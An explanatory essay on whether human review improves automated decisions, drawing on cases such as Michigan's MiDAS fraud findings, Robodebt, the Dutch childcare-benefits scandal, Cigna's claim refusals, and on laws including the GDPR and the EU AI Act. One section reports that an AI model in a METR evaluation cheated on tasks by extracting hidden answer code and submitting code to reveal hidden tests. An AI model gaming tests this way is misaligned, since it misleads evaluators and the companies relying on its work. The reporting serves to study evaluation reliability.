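Perdomo and his co-authors write that a high-risk label should be a self-negating prophecy, because the school is supposed to stop it from coming true. This makes later accuracy hard to interpret. If 30 of 100 flagged pupils would drop out without help, and the school prevents 10 of those dropouts, only 20 will drop out. The model will then seem to have overestimated the risk, and the apparent error will grow the more the school helps.

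A gain of about five points from successful help is far too small to explain why 80 percent of the pupils to whom the Wisconsin system gave a 35 percent chance of graduating did graduate. But it could have made the system look slightly less accurate than it was.

Retraining can make a model underestimate the risk to pupils who need help. Wisconsin fitted new models every year to the latest pupils whose outcomes it knew. If pupils with poor attendance graduate because counsellors helped them, a new model may give poor attendance too little weight and rank similar pupils as lower risk. Those pupils could then miss out on the help that earlier pupils needed to graduate. A record of who received help would let the department correct for this, but Wisconsin did not systematically keep one.

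Overrides are hard to judge for the same reason, as with the probation officers who raised people's risk levels. If a counsellor gets help for a pupil rated low-risk and the help works, the pupil's success may make the override look like a mistake.

Acting on a prediction can also make it appear correct. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture and the patient showed signs of failing organs. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, so some patients may meet the definition because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They consider a large effect unlikely because the hospitals were already using alerts from the old version, and recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new one arrived.

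An agency can avoid both problems by first recording a system's predictions without showing them to anyone. After launch, it could withhold a random share of the warnings and compare cases with and without them to learn how accurate the predictions are and whether acting on them helps. Withholding warnings is hard to justify if they clearly save lives, but in Wisconsin nobody knew whether they did any good.

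### One model, three scores

A system's test score can depend on a choice that few readers will notice. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not measure how long the model can keep running.

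GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate of the model's performance depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
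|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how researchers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, succeeds honestly at three, fails at three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the researcher excludes those attempts and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. If the model's limit is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, the same behaviour places these tasks beyond its limit, exactly at it or well within it, depending on the rule.

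Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives credit for work that nobody would want. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged the model's software and research abilities to be not far beyond those of its best competitors, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

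A company that uses such a model has no hidden answer key, and a reviewer who accepts any code that passes the tests would accept some of the cheating. To catch it, the reviewer would have to read the code or the record of how the model produced it, which takes much longer. The company also can't assume its model will cheat as much as METR found, because METR believes the amount also depends on how people word the task.

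## Case records of automated decisions with and without review

When an automated system fails badly enough, auditors, courts and public inquiries reopen its past decisions. Their records show what the people working with the system did, which test scores can't show. The most useful records come from Michigan, where the state re-examined more than 60,000 findings of unemployment fraud, some made by a computer alone and others with staff involvement.

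### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and the benefits people had claimed, and sent a questionnaire to anyone it flagged. According to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, the agency's rules treated claimants who did not reply within 10 days (14 by post) as having deliberately misled it. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

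Accounts of MiDAS often compare two error rates from different stages of the state's review, 93 percent for the computer's findings and 44 percent for findings with some human involvement.

| Stage of the review | Computer alone, share reversed | Staff involved, share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 93% of 22,427 | – |
| May 2017, interim | – | 47.5% of 14,454 |
| August 2017, final | 85% of 40,195 | 44% of 22,589 |

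Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93 percent figure, and Michigan Building Trades (2017) gives the underlying count of 20,965 reversals. The proper comparison is between the final figures of 85 percent and 44 percent, which come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the later 40,195 cases include all of the first 22,427, the agency reversed only about 74 percent of the rest.

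The remaining 41-point gap cannot be attributed to human review, because the agency did not refer cases to investigators at random. The referred cases may have been stronger or weaker from the start. The figures also cover only people who received a fraud penalty, so they leave out flagged claimants whose cases an investigator reviewed and dropped.

Suppose that investigators received 1,000 flagged cases and that 850 were not fraud, the same share as among the computer's findings. To reduce the share of wrong findings to 44 percent without letting off anyone guilty, they would have had to drop about 732 of the 850, or 86 percent. But the published figures would also fit if only 440 of the 1,000 cases were wrong to begin with and the investigators approved every one.

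### What staff involvement meant

According to the court, staff who decided cases used the same "logic trees" as the computer. If a claimant had not answered the questionnaire, those rules required a finding of fraud, whether staff or the computer applied them.

The case files also show that a person may have done very little. An agency witness said that an examiner had decided one claimant's cases, but the system's log lists the decisive steps under "batch", its label for automatic processing, and they took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In another file, an employee typed in answers the claimant had given two years earlier and opened the cases. The computer closed them about four hours later.

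The reasons for the reversals point to a fault in the rules. In the interim review of cases with staff involvement, 72 percent of reversals concerned people whose wages the agency had averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). For example, someone who earned $7,800 in six weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $600 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the seven when they were out of work. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging. Reversals for all other reasons, such as new information from the claimant, made up only 13 percent of the cases reviewed.

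A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency reversed averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not. It also said that most people whose findings it reversed in the final review had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. That distinction greatly affected how much claimants owed. For one of those who sued, the agency added a $28,380 penalty to a $7,095 overpayment.

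Claimants could also appeal for review. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 ruling that cleared two of the agency's supervisors of liability, lists five stages for challenging a finding. But appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7 percent, while 62,784 went unchallenged. Some claimants said they had never seen the notices, which the agency had sent to old addresses or posted to online accounts they no longer used.

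The people who stopped the system were looking at the pattern of its decisions. Staff told the agency's director that it was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions switched off in August 2015, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency's head of policy testified that he had earlier advised against the decision rules but nobody had acted on his advice.

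A consultant had also suggested that examiners review the computer's recommendations but need a manager's approval to disagree with them. The consultant urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". Examiners following that advice might have overridden few recommendations. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

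### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake over a longer period. From 2015, its Department of Human Services compared the fortnightly earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, divided the annual figure by 26 and raised a debt if the result did not match the reported earnings, according to Information Age.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work, even though she had reported everything correctly.

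Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, while Information Age reports that 526,000 people received notices.

Before Robodebt, officials who found a mismatch often asked the employer for payroll records. The new scheme left recipients to explain the difference themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier, and used the average if they could not. Without the request to employers, officials lost a step that would have shown them which weeks the person had worked. The change also removed a limit on the number of cases, and the department went from opening about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

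IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who took the main lesson of the later public inquiry to be that there should have been "a human in the loop". Human review would have helped if officials had collected payslips. If they had only checked the scheme's calculations, they would have found no error, because A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. An official could reach a lawful decision only by refusing to use the rule, and Michigan's reversals suggest that staff working under such a rule usually apply it.

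Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, yet the scheme ran until 2019. The tribunal's review helped the people who appealed, but the department kept applying the rule to everyone else. According to LSJ, officials in another department had already raised the need for a change in the law in January and February 2015.

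The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that agencies publish their business rules so that independent experts can examine them. Publishing the rules seems the more useful of the two here, because one expert who spotted the unlawful averaging could have challenged every debt that relied on it.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

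Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for checking, with non-Dutch nationality as one of the risk factors. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why the model had selected a family.

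The lack of an explanation may have mattered less than the repayment rule officials had to apply. The tax authority interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not prove that they had paid their own share of the costs. A parent who received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to return the full €10,000. An official could review the file carefully, correctly identify the missing €200 and still have to demand a repayment that would ruin the family. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019, so parents who appealed often lost there too.

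Some of the harm began with investigators rather than the model. One team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agencies those parents used. A parliamentary committee described the affair as an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The scandal is strong evidence that having officials involved does not guarantee protection, but weaker evidence about automation, because people would have caused much of the damage without a computer.

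### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna, unlike the Dutch officials, had not opened the files when they refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months. Internal records showed that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. Former employees said that the software marked mismatches for refusal and a doctor signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 claims.

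If that account is right, the doctors signed the software's decisions without changing any, so their catch rate and false-override rate were both zero and their accuracy was the same as the software's.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, which it used on about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna said that the review starts after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and that most patients pay nothing extra if a claim is refused. It also said that the vast majority of claims PxDx checks are paid automatically, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims.

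None of this shows how many refusals were wrong. A refusal can be correct even if the review was short, since a simple rule about billing codes might be right nearly every time. Refusals could also be a tiny share of all claims and still be mostly wrong. The chair of a congressional committee pointed out that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve care in advance, and that about 80 percent of the appealed refusals were overturned, ProPublica reported. But those figures are for a different process, and the overturn rate, as with nH Predict, covers only refusals that patients appealed. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal.

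ProPublica followed one claim in which Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although finding one was the purpose of the test. An independent doctor then read the medical record, decided that the test had been necessary, and overturned the refusal.

Doctors can also rush when they do have a file to read. In an account carried by PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, a former Cigna doctor described a different process, in which nurses prepared refusals for doctors to approve. She said colleagues pasted in the nurse's wording and moved on to keep up with their targets, a habit known inside the company as "click and close". Cigna replied that it does not allow its doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation.

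Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors refused claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". A judge has ruled partly for Cigna, accepting that three of the plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Neither side has publicly established how often the refusals were wrong, though the documents may eventually show this.

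### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

The best-known example in favour of human review is from 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he correctly reported a malfunction. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

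Petrov doubted the alarm for several reasons that the satellite system could not take into account. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and had faults, and ground radar showed nothing. An attack was also unlikely on any given night. Suppose the chance was 1 in 100,000, and the system would detect every attack but also raise a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. An alarm would then mean only about a 1 percent chance of a real attack, even before considering the small number of missiles or the lack of radar confirmation.

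As a reviewer, he therefore had independent evidence, relevant training and the freedom to disagree, though his superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log that night. Michigan's examiners had little freedom to disagree, and Cigna's doctors, according to the former employees, had no independent evidence.

Even so, the case does not show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. His superiors would have decided whether to retaliate, and they might also have doubted the warning. It also does not show how often an officer in his position would judge correctly, since a more obedient officer might have passed the alarm on and a more sceptical one might dismiss a real attack.

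### Errors that leave no scandal

A person who checks a machine's decisions may prevent a disaster without anyone hearing about it. Petrov's decision became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. More ordinary corrections leave even less trace, because a claimant may never learn that a computer wrongly denied their claim and an official reversed the denial.

Mistakes that reviewers add are just as easy to miss. Suppose a machine that is 90 percent accurate decides 100,000 cases, and reviewers catch 40 percent of its errors but wrongly reverse 5 percent of its correct decisions. They would correct 4,000 decisions and introduce 4,500 new errors. The 4,500 people affected have nothing obvious in common, because different officials decided their cases for different reasons. A lawyer would therefore struggle to bring a single lawsuit on their behalf, whereas people harmed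 by one faulty line of code could all cite it as the cause.

Inquiries therefore tend to find errors that come from a shared rule, such as income averaging, and to miss errors scattered among individual officials. This makes machines look worse than people. Inquiries also rarely examine systems in which reviewers caught the mistakes in time, which makes review look worse than it is. Nobody can tell from the scandals alone which distortion is larger.

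Case records are much better at showing how a failure happened than how often review fails. The Michigan files, for example, show that staff and software applied the same rule, which a comparison of error rates could not have revealed. To find out how often review fails, agencies would need random samples like the one suggested earlier for insurers, but including decisions that their reviewers overturned. Michigan rechecked its unappealed fraud findings, but not the cases of people its investigators had cleared.

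## What review is for besides accuracy, and what the law asks

Even if a random sample had shown that Michigan's examiners made the computer's fraud findings slightly worse, some claimants would still have wanted a person to look at their case, so that they could explain themselves or find out why the state was calling them dishonest. Review can meet these needs even if it catches few errors, but that depends on what the reviewer does, and laws that require review are often vague about this.

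### A hearing, reasons and attention to the individual case

Human review could be justified for at least four reasons even if it lowers accuracy. The person affected gets a chance to be heard. They receive reasons that they can dispute. Someone is accountable for the result. And the reviewer can consider the individual case, whereas a statistical model treats it as one of a group of similar cases.

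Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, develops the last of these, which he calls individual justice. This is the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. A machine-learning model generalizes from earlier cases, so giving it more facts about a claimant only lets it compare the claimant with a narrower group.

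People also generalize. An official who disbelieves a claimant because similar stories have turned out to be false is doing roughly what the model does, but with fewer cases and less accurate recall of them. Binns's argument supports the claim that individual justice requires a person, but not that any particular reviewer provides it.

The other reasons for review also require more than a person's presence. An official who silently checks a file before the decision may correct errors, but this does not give the claimant a hearing. Explaining a decision may not require a person at all, since software can print the rule and the figures behind a refusal. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on oversight usually centres on the professional using the system. Ji thinks it should also examine whether the person subject to the decision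 has room to understand, question and reshape it.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be quantified. But they think people often do badly at reviewing an algorithm's output. Together, these points support leaving some decisions to people from the start more strongly than they support letting a machine decide and adding a reviewer.

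### The case for a better machine decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the machine's lack of individual consideration or reasoned judgement, and harm to society. He finds that none justifies a general right. He also points out that people design and build automated systems, so the dispute is about when a person is involved.

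Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This right would cover due process, privacy and equality, as well as whether scores match frequencies. Machines are fast, apply the same rule to everyone, and are easier to test than officials. An auditor can run 10,000 files through a machine twice, changing only the claimants' nationality the second time, and count how many decisions change. The same test wouldn't work on an official, who would remember the files.

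Individual appeals can increase the number of errors, as Huq argues in *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay in the online magazine Psyche. He gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 grades are too low. Ten of those 100 pupils appeal, and so do 60 pupils whose low grades are correct. The appeal panel raises the grades of 8 of the 10 and 12 of the 60. It is four times as likely to grant a deserved appeal as an undeserved one, yet the number of wrong grades rises from 100 to 104. Huq concludes that review should cover the tool's overall performance as well as single cases. His conclusion fits Michigan and Robodebt, where one faulty rule produced most of the errors and appeals corrected few of them.

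Huq's proposal has a weakness: it requires checking a machine against the right outcomes, which is often impossible because outcomes are missing or the labels only stand in for them. A person wrongly refused by a good system also still needs someone to correct the decision. Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical or morally charged judgements or that offer nothing suitable to predict. He and Binns may not disagree much about those decisions.

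### Green's argument that review protects bad systems

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, agrees with neither side. Green, who also ran the experiments with Chen described earlier, collected 41 laws, guidance documents and papers about American risk tools. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. His argument has four steps:

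1. These policies assume that people can oversee algorithms.
2. Most evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably. They accept wrong advice and reject right advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.
3. A requirement for review therefore makes a flawed system look safe, so agencies adopt tools that they ought to repair or abandon.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who used the tool, and the people who chose it escape.

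The second step of Green's argument was a fair summary of the laboratory evidence in 2022 but is too sweeping now. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline workers overrode many wrong scores, and the later trials in Colorado and Northampton County suggest that child protection staff can use a score well. His claim holds up better for reviewers who have only the information the machine uses.

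Green relies on examples for the third step. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk tool in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, a better safeguard than discretion is needed. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

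These cases show that officials use human review to defend a tool. Green claims that review lets bad systems through, but this is right only if officials would probably have dropped or repaired the tool without that defence. Nobody has measured how often they would have.

His argument depends only partly on reviewers being bad at their job. Critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, and a reviewer who caught every false match would make it harder for them to get the system withdrawn. Someone who doesn't share that objection will see such a reviewer as an improvement.

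### Blame without control

The fourth step draws on Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

Green's example is a man Detroit police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed how officers had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Treating such a match as proof is a serious mistake, but anyone who gives the system to a whole department can expect some detective to make it.

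One reason for review is to have a person answer for the decision, but a reviewer can properly do that only if they had the power to make a different one. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could officially change the result, but according to EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above.

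That case appears in the EDPS's 2025 paper, which discusses 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. Some are about the machine, such as the belief that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Others are that reviewers have the authority to disagree, know what their employer expects of them, and want to protect the people affected. The paper mostly gives one example for each assumption, which shows that the assumption can fail but not how often.

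The EDPS still sees a place for review, provided reviewers have a way to intervene, the information needed to judge a decision, real freedom to override it, and the right intentions. It wants organizations to base their review processes on evidence and have outsiders audit them.

### Testing Green's demand for proof

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and why this one is trustworthy. It would then run experiments to test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring its reviewers after adoption.

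A large agency has no good reason to object to the cost of testing. For yes-or-no decisions, it mainly needs to know whether more than half of the overrides are right. Checking about 200 overrides would give it roughly a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a reviewer who is right in 60 percent of them from one who is right in half. If officials overrode 5 percent of decisions, the agency would need about 4,000 cases to get 200 overrides. It would also need a credible way to find the right answers.

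Choosing a realistic test is harder. Members of the public in an experiment lack the private information that seems to have helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County. A tool could therefore fail Green's first round even though experienced staff would have reviewed its decisions well. An agency could avoid this by having its own officials review machine decisions on real cases, with their usual access to records and claimants, before the decisions took effect.

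Green also asks mainly whether the algorithm improves human decisions (augmentation), not whether human review improves the algorithm's decisions. Except for routine decisions with a trustworthy algorithm, he would have people decide alone or mostly alone by default, and he does not demand the same proof for that arrangement. Statistical rules have often matched or beaten experts since 1954, so an agency that waits for proof before using an algorithm may be keeping the less accurate method.

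Choosing a method because the public approves of it can make decisions less accurate. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, responded to pressure from residents by dropping a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to relying on human judgment and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Green could reply that residents are entitled to choose a method they trust, but some of them presumably kept their defective pipes for longer as a result.

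Monitoring after adoption is the easiest part of the proposal to defend, and airport security already has a method for it. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags at unpredictable times, then shows the screener whether they caught each one. This continuously measures the catch rate, and the EDPS recommends the method to keep reviewers alert.

These tests would not show whether review serves its other purposes. To learn that, an agency would have to find out whether reviewers read what claimants sent in, whether claimants understood the reasons they received, and whether a reviewer who disagreed with the machine could act on the disagreement.

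### What the law requires

Green reported in 2022 that no policy required an agency to test how well people and an algorithm work together before using them. The table shows whether five current laws require such a test.

| Law | Role of the reviewer | Does it require evidence that review works? |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Restricts important decisions made solely by automated means | No |
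| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively | Not explicitly; developers must assess which oversight measures are needed |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Mostly a right to human intervention after the decision | No |
| Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition | "Meaningful human review" of important government decisions | No; agencies must test the software |
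| California's 2024 law on health insurers (SB 1120) | Only a qualified clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary | Partly; insurers must periodically review the tool's performance, use and outcomes |

Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that most systems probably escape these rules because a person plays some part in the decision. An organization therefore has a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. European regulators have tried to prevent this by saying that a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement.

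In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid. The case involved a woman who had been refused a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 then covers the score even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

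After this ruling, lenders and regulators need to know how heavily staff rely on a score. How often staff agree with the score doesn't show, on its own, whether they rely on it too much. The EDPS cites an audit which found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. As with RisCanvi in Catalonia, they may or may not have relied on the tool too much. If regulators treat frequent agreement as proof that decisions are automated, as some guidance cited by Green suggests, organizations have a reason to encourage staff to override scores, whether or not the overrides are right.

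Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its decisions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. A regulator could read the word "effectively" in the article as requiring proof that oversight works, but the article sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors and doesn't prescribe a test of reviewers.

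These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 set new dates for them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The UK has moved towards review on request. Its 2025 law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and keeps tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other important decisions, an organization may automate if it informs people and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. This saves the expense of checking every case, but it depends on people coming forward, which few claimants did in Michigan.

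American rules vary by state. California's law comes closest to requiring evidence, because an insurer that carefully examined a tool's "use" and "outcomes" might notice that its doctors never disagreed with the tool. But the insurer could also stop once it was satisfied that the software was accurate. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes newer public-sector frameworks in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana that include impact assessments and human review. He proposes also testing whether staff can still detect a system's failures after long use. In his research, people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

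### Whether people accept decisions more readily

An agency might also keep a reviewer because the public prefers one. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanizing. Huq mentions a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. That survey is weak evidence of how people view automation, since virtual care often means seeing a doctor on a screen.

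Most of this evidence compares a person with a machine, so it is less informative about machine decisions that a person reviews. In the European bank experiment and in Sele and Chugunova's, people took up a machine's advice more readily when a person could change it. But those people could refuse or change the advice themselves. Someone denied benefits by an agency cannot, so they may react differently.

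Some of the preference for human decision-makers may be a preference for a fair procedure. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that members of the public rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret. An agency that cannot afford a reviewer for every case might recover some trust by letting people respond and explaining the result. However, the participants were judging imagined cases and had nothing at stake.

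Preferences may also change as people get used to the technology. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public may in time call for decisions made by AI. For now, a reviewer probably makes some decisions easier to accept, including wrong ones. But people may lose trust if they learn how little the reviewer did, as Cigna's patients may have done.
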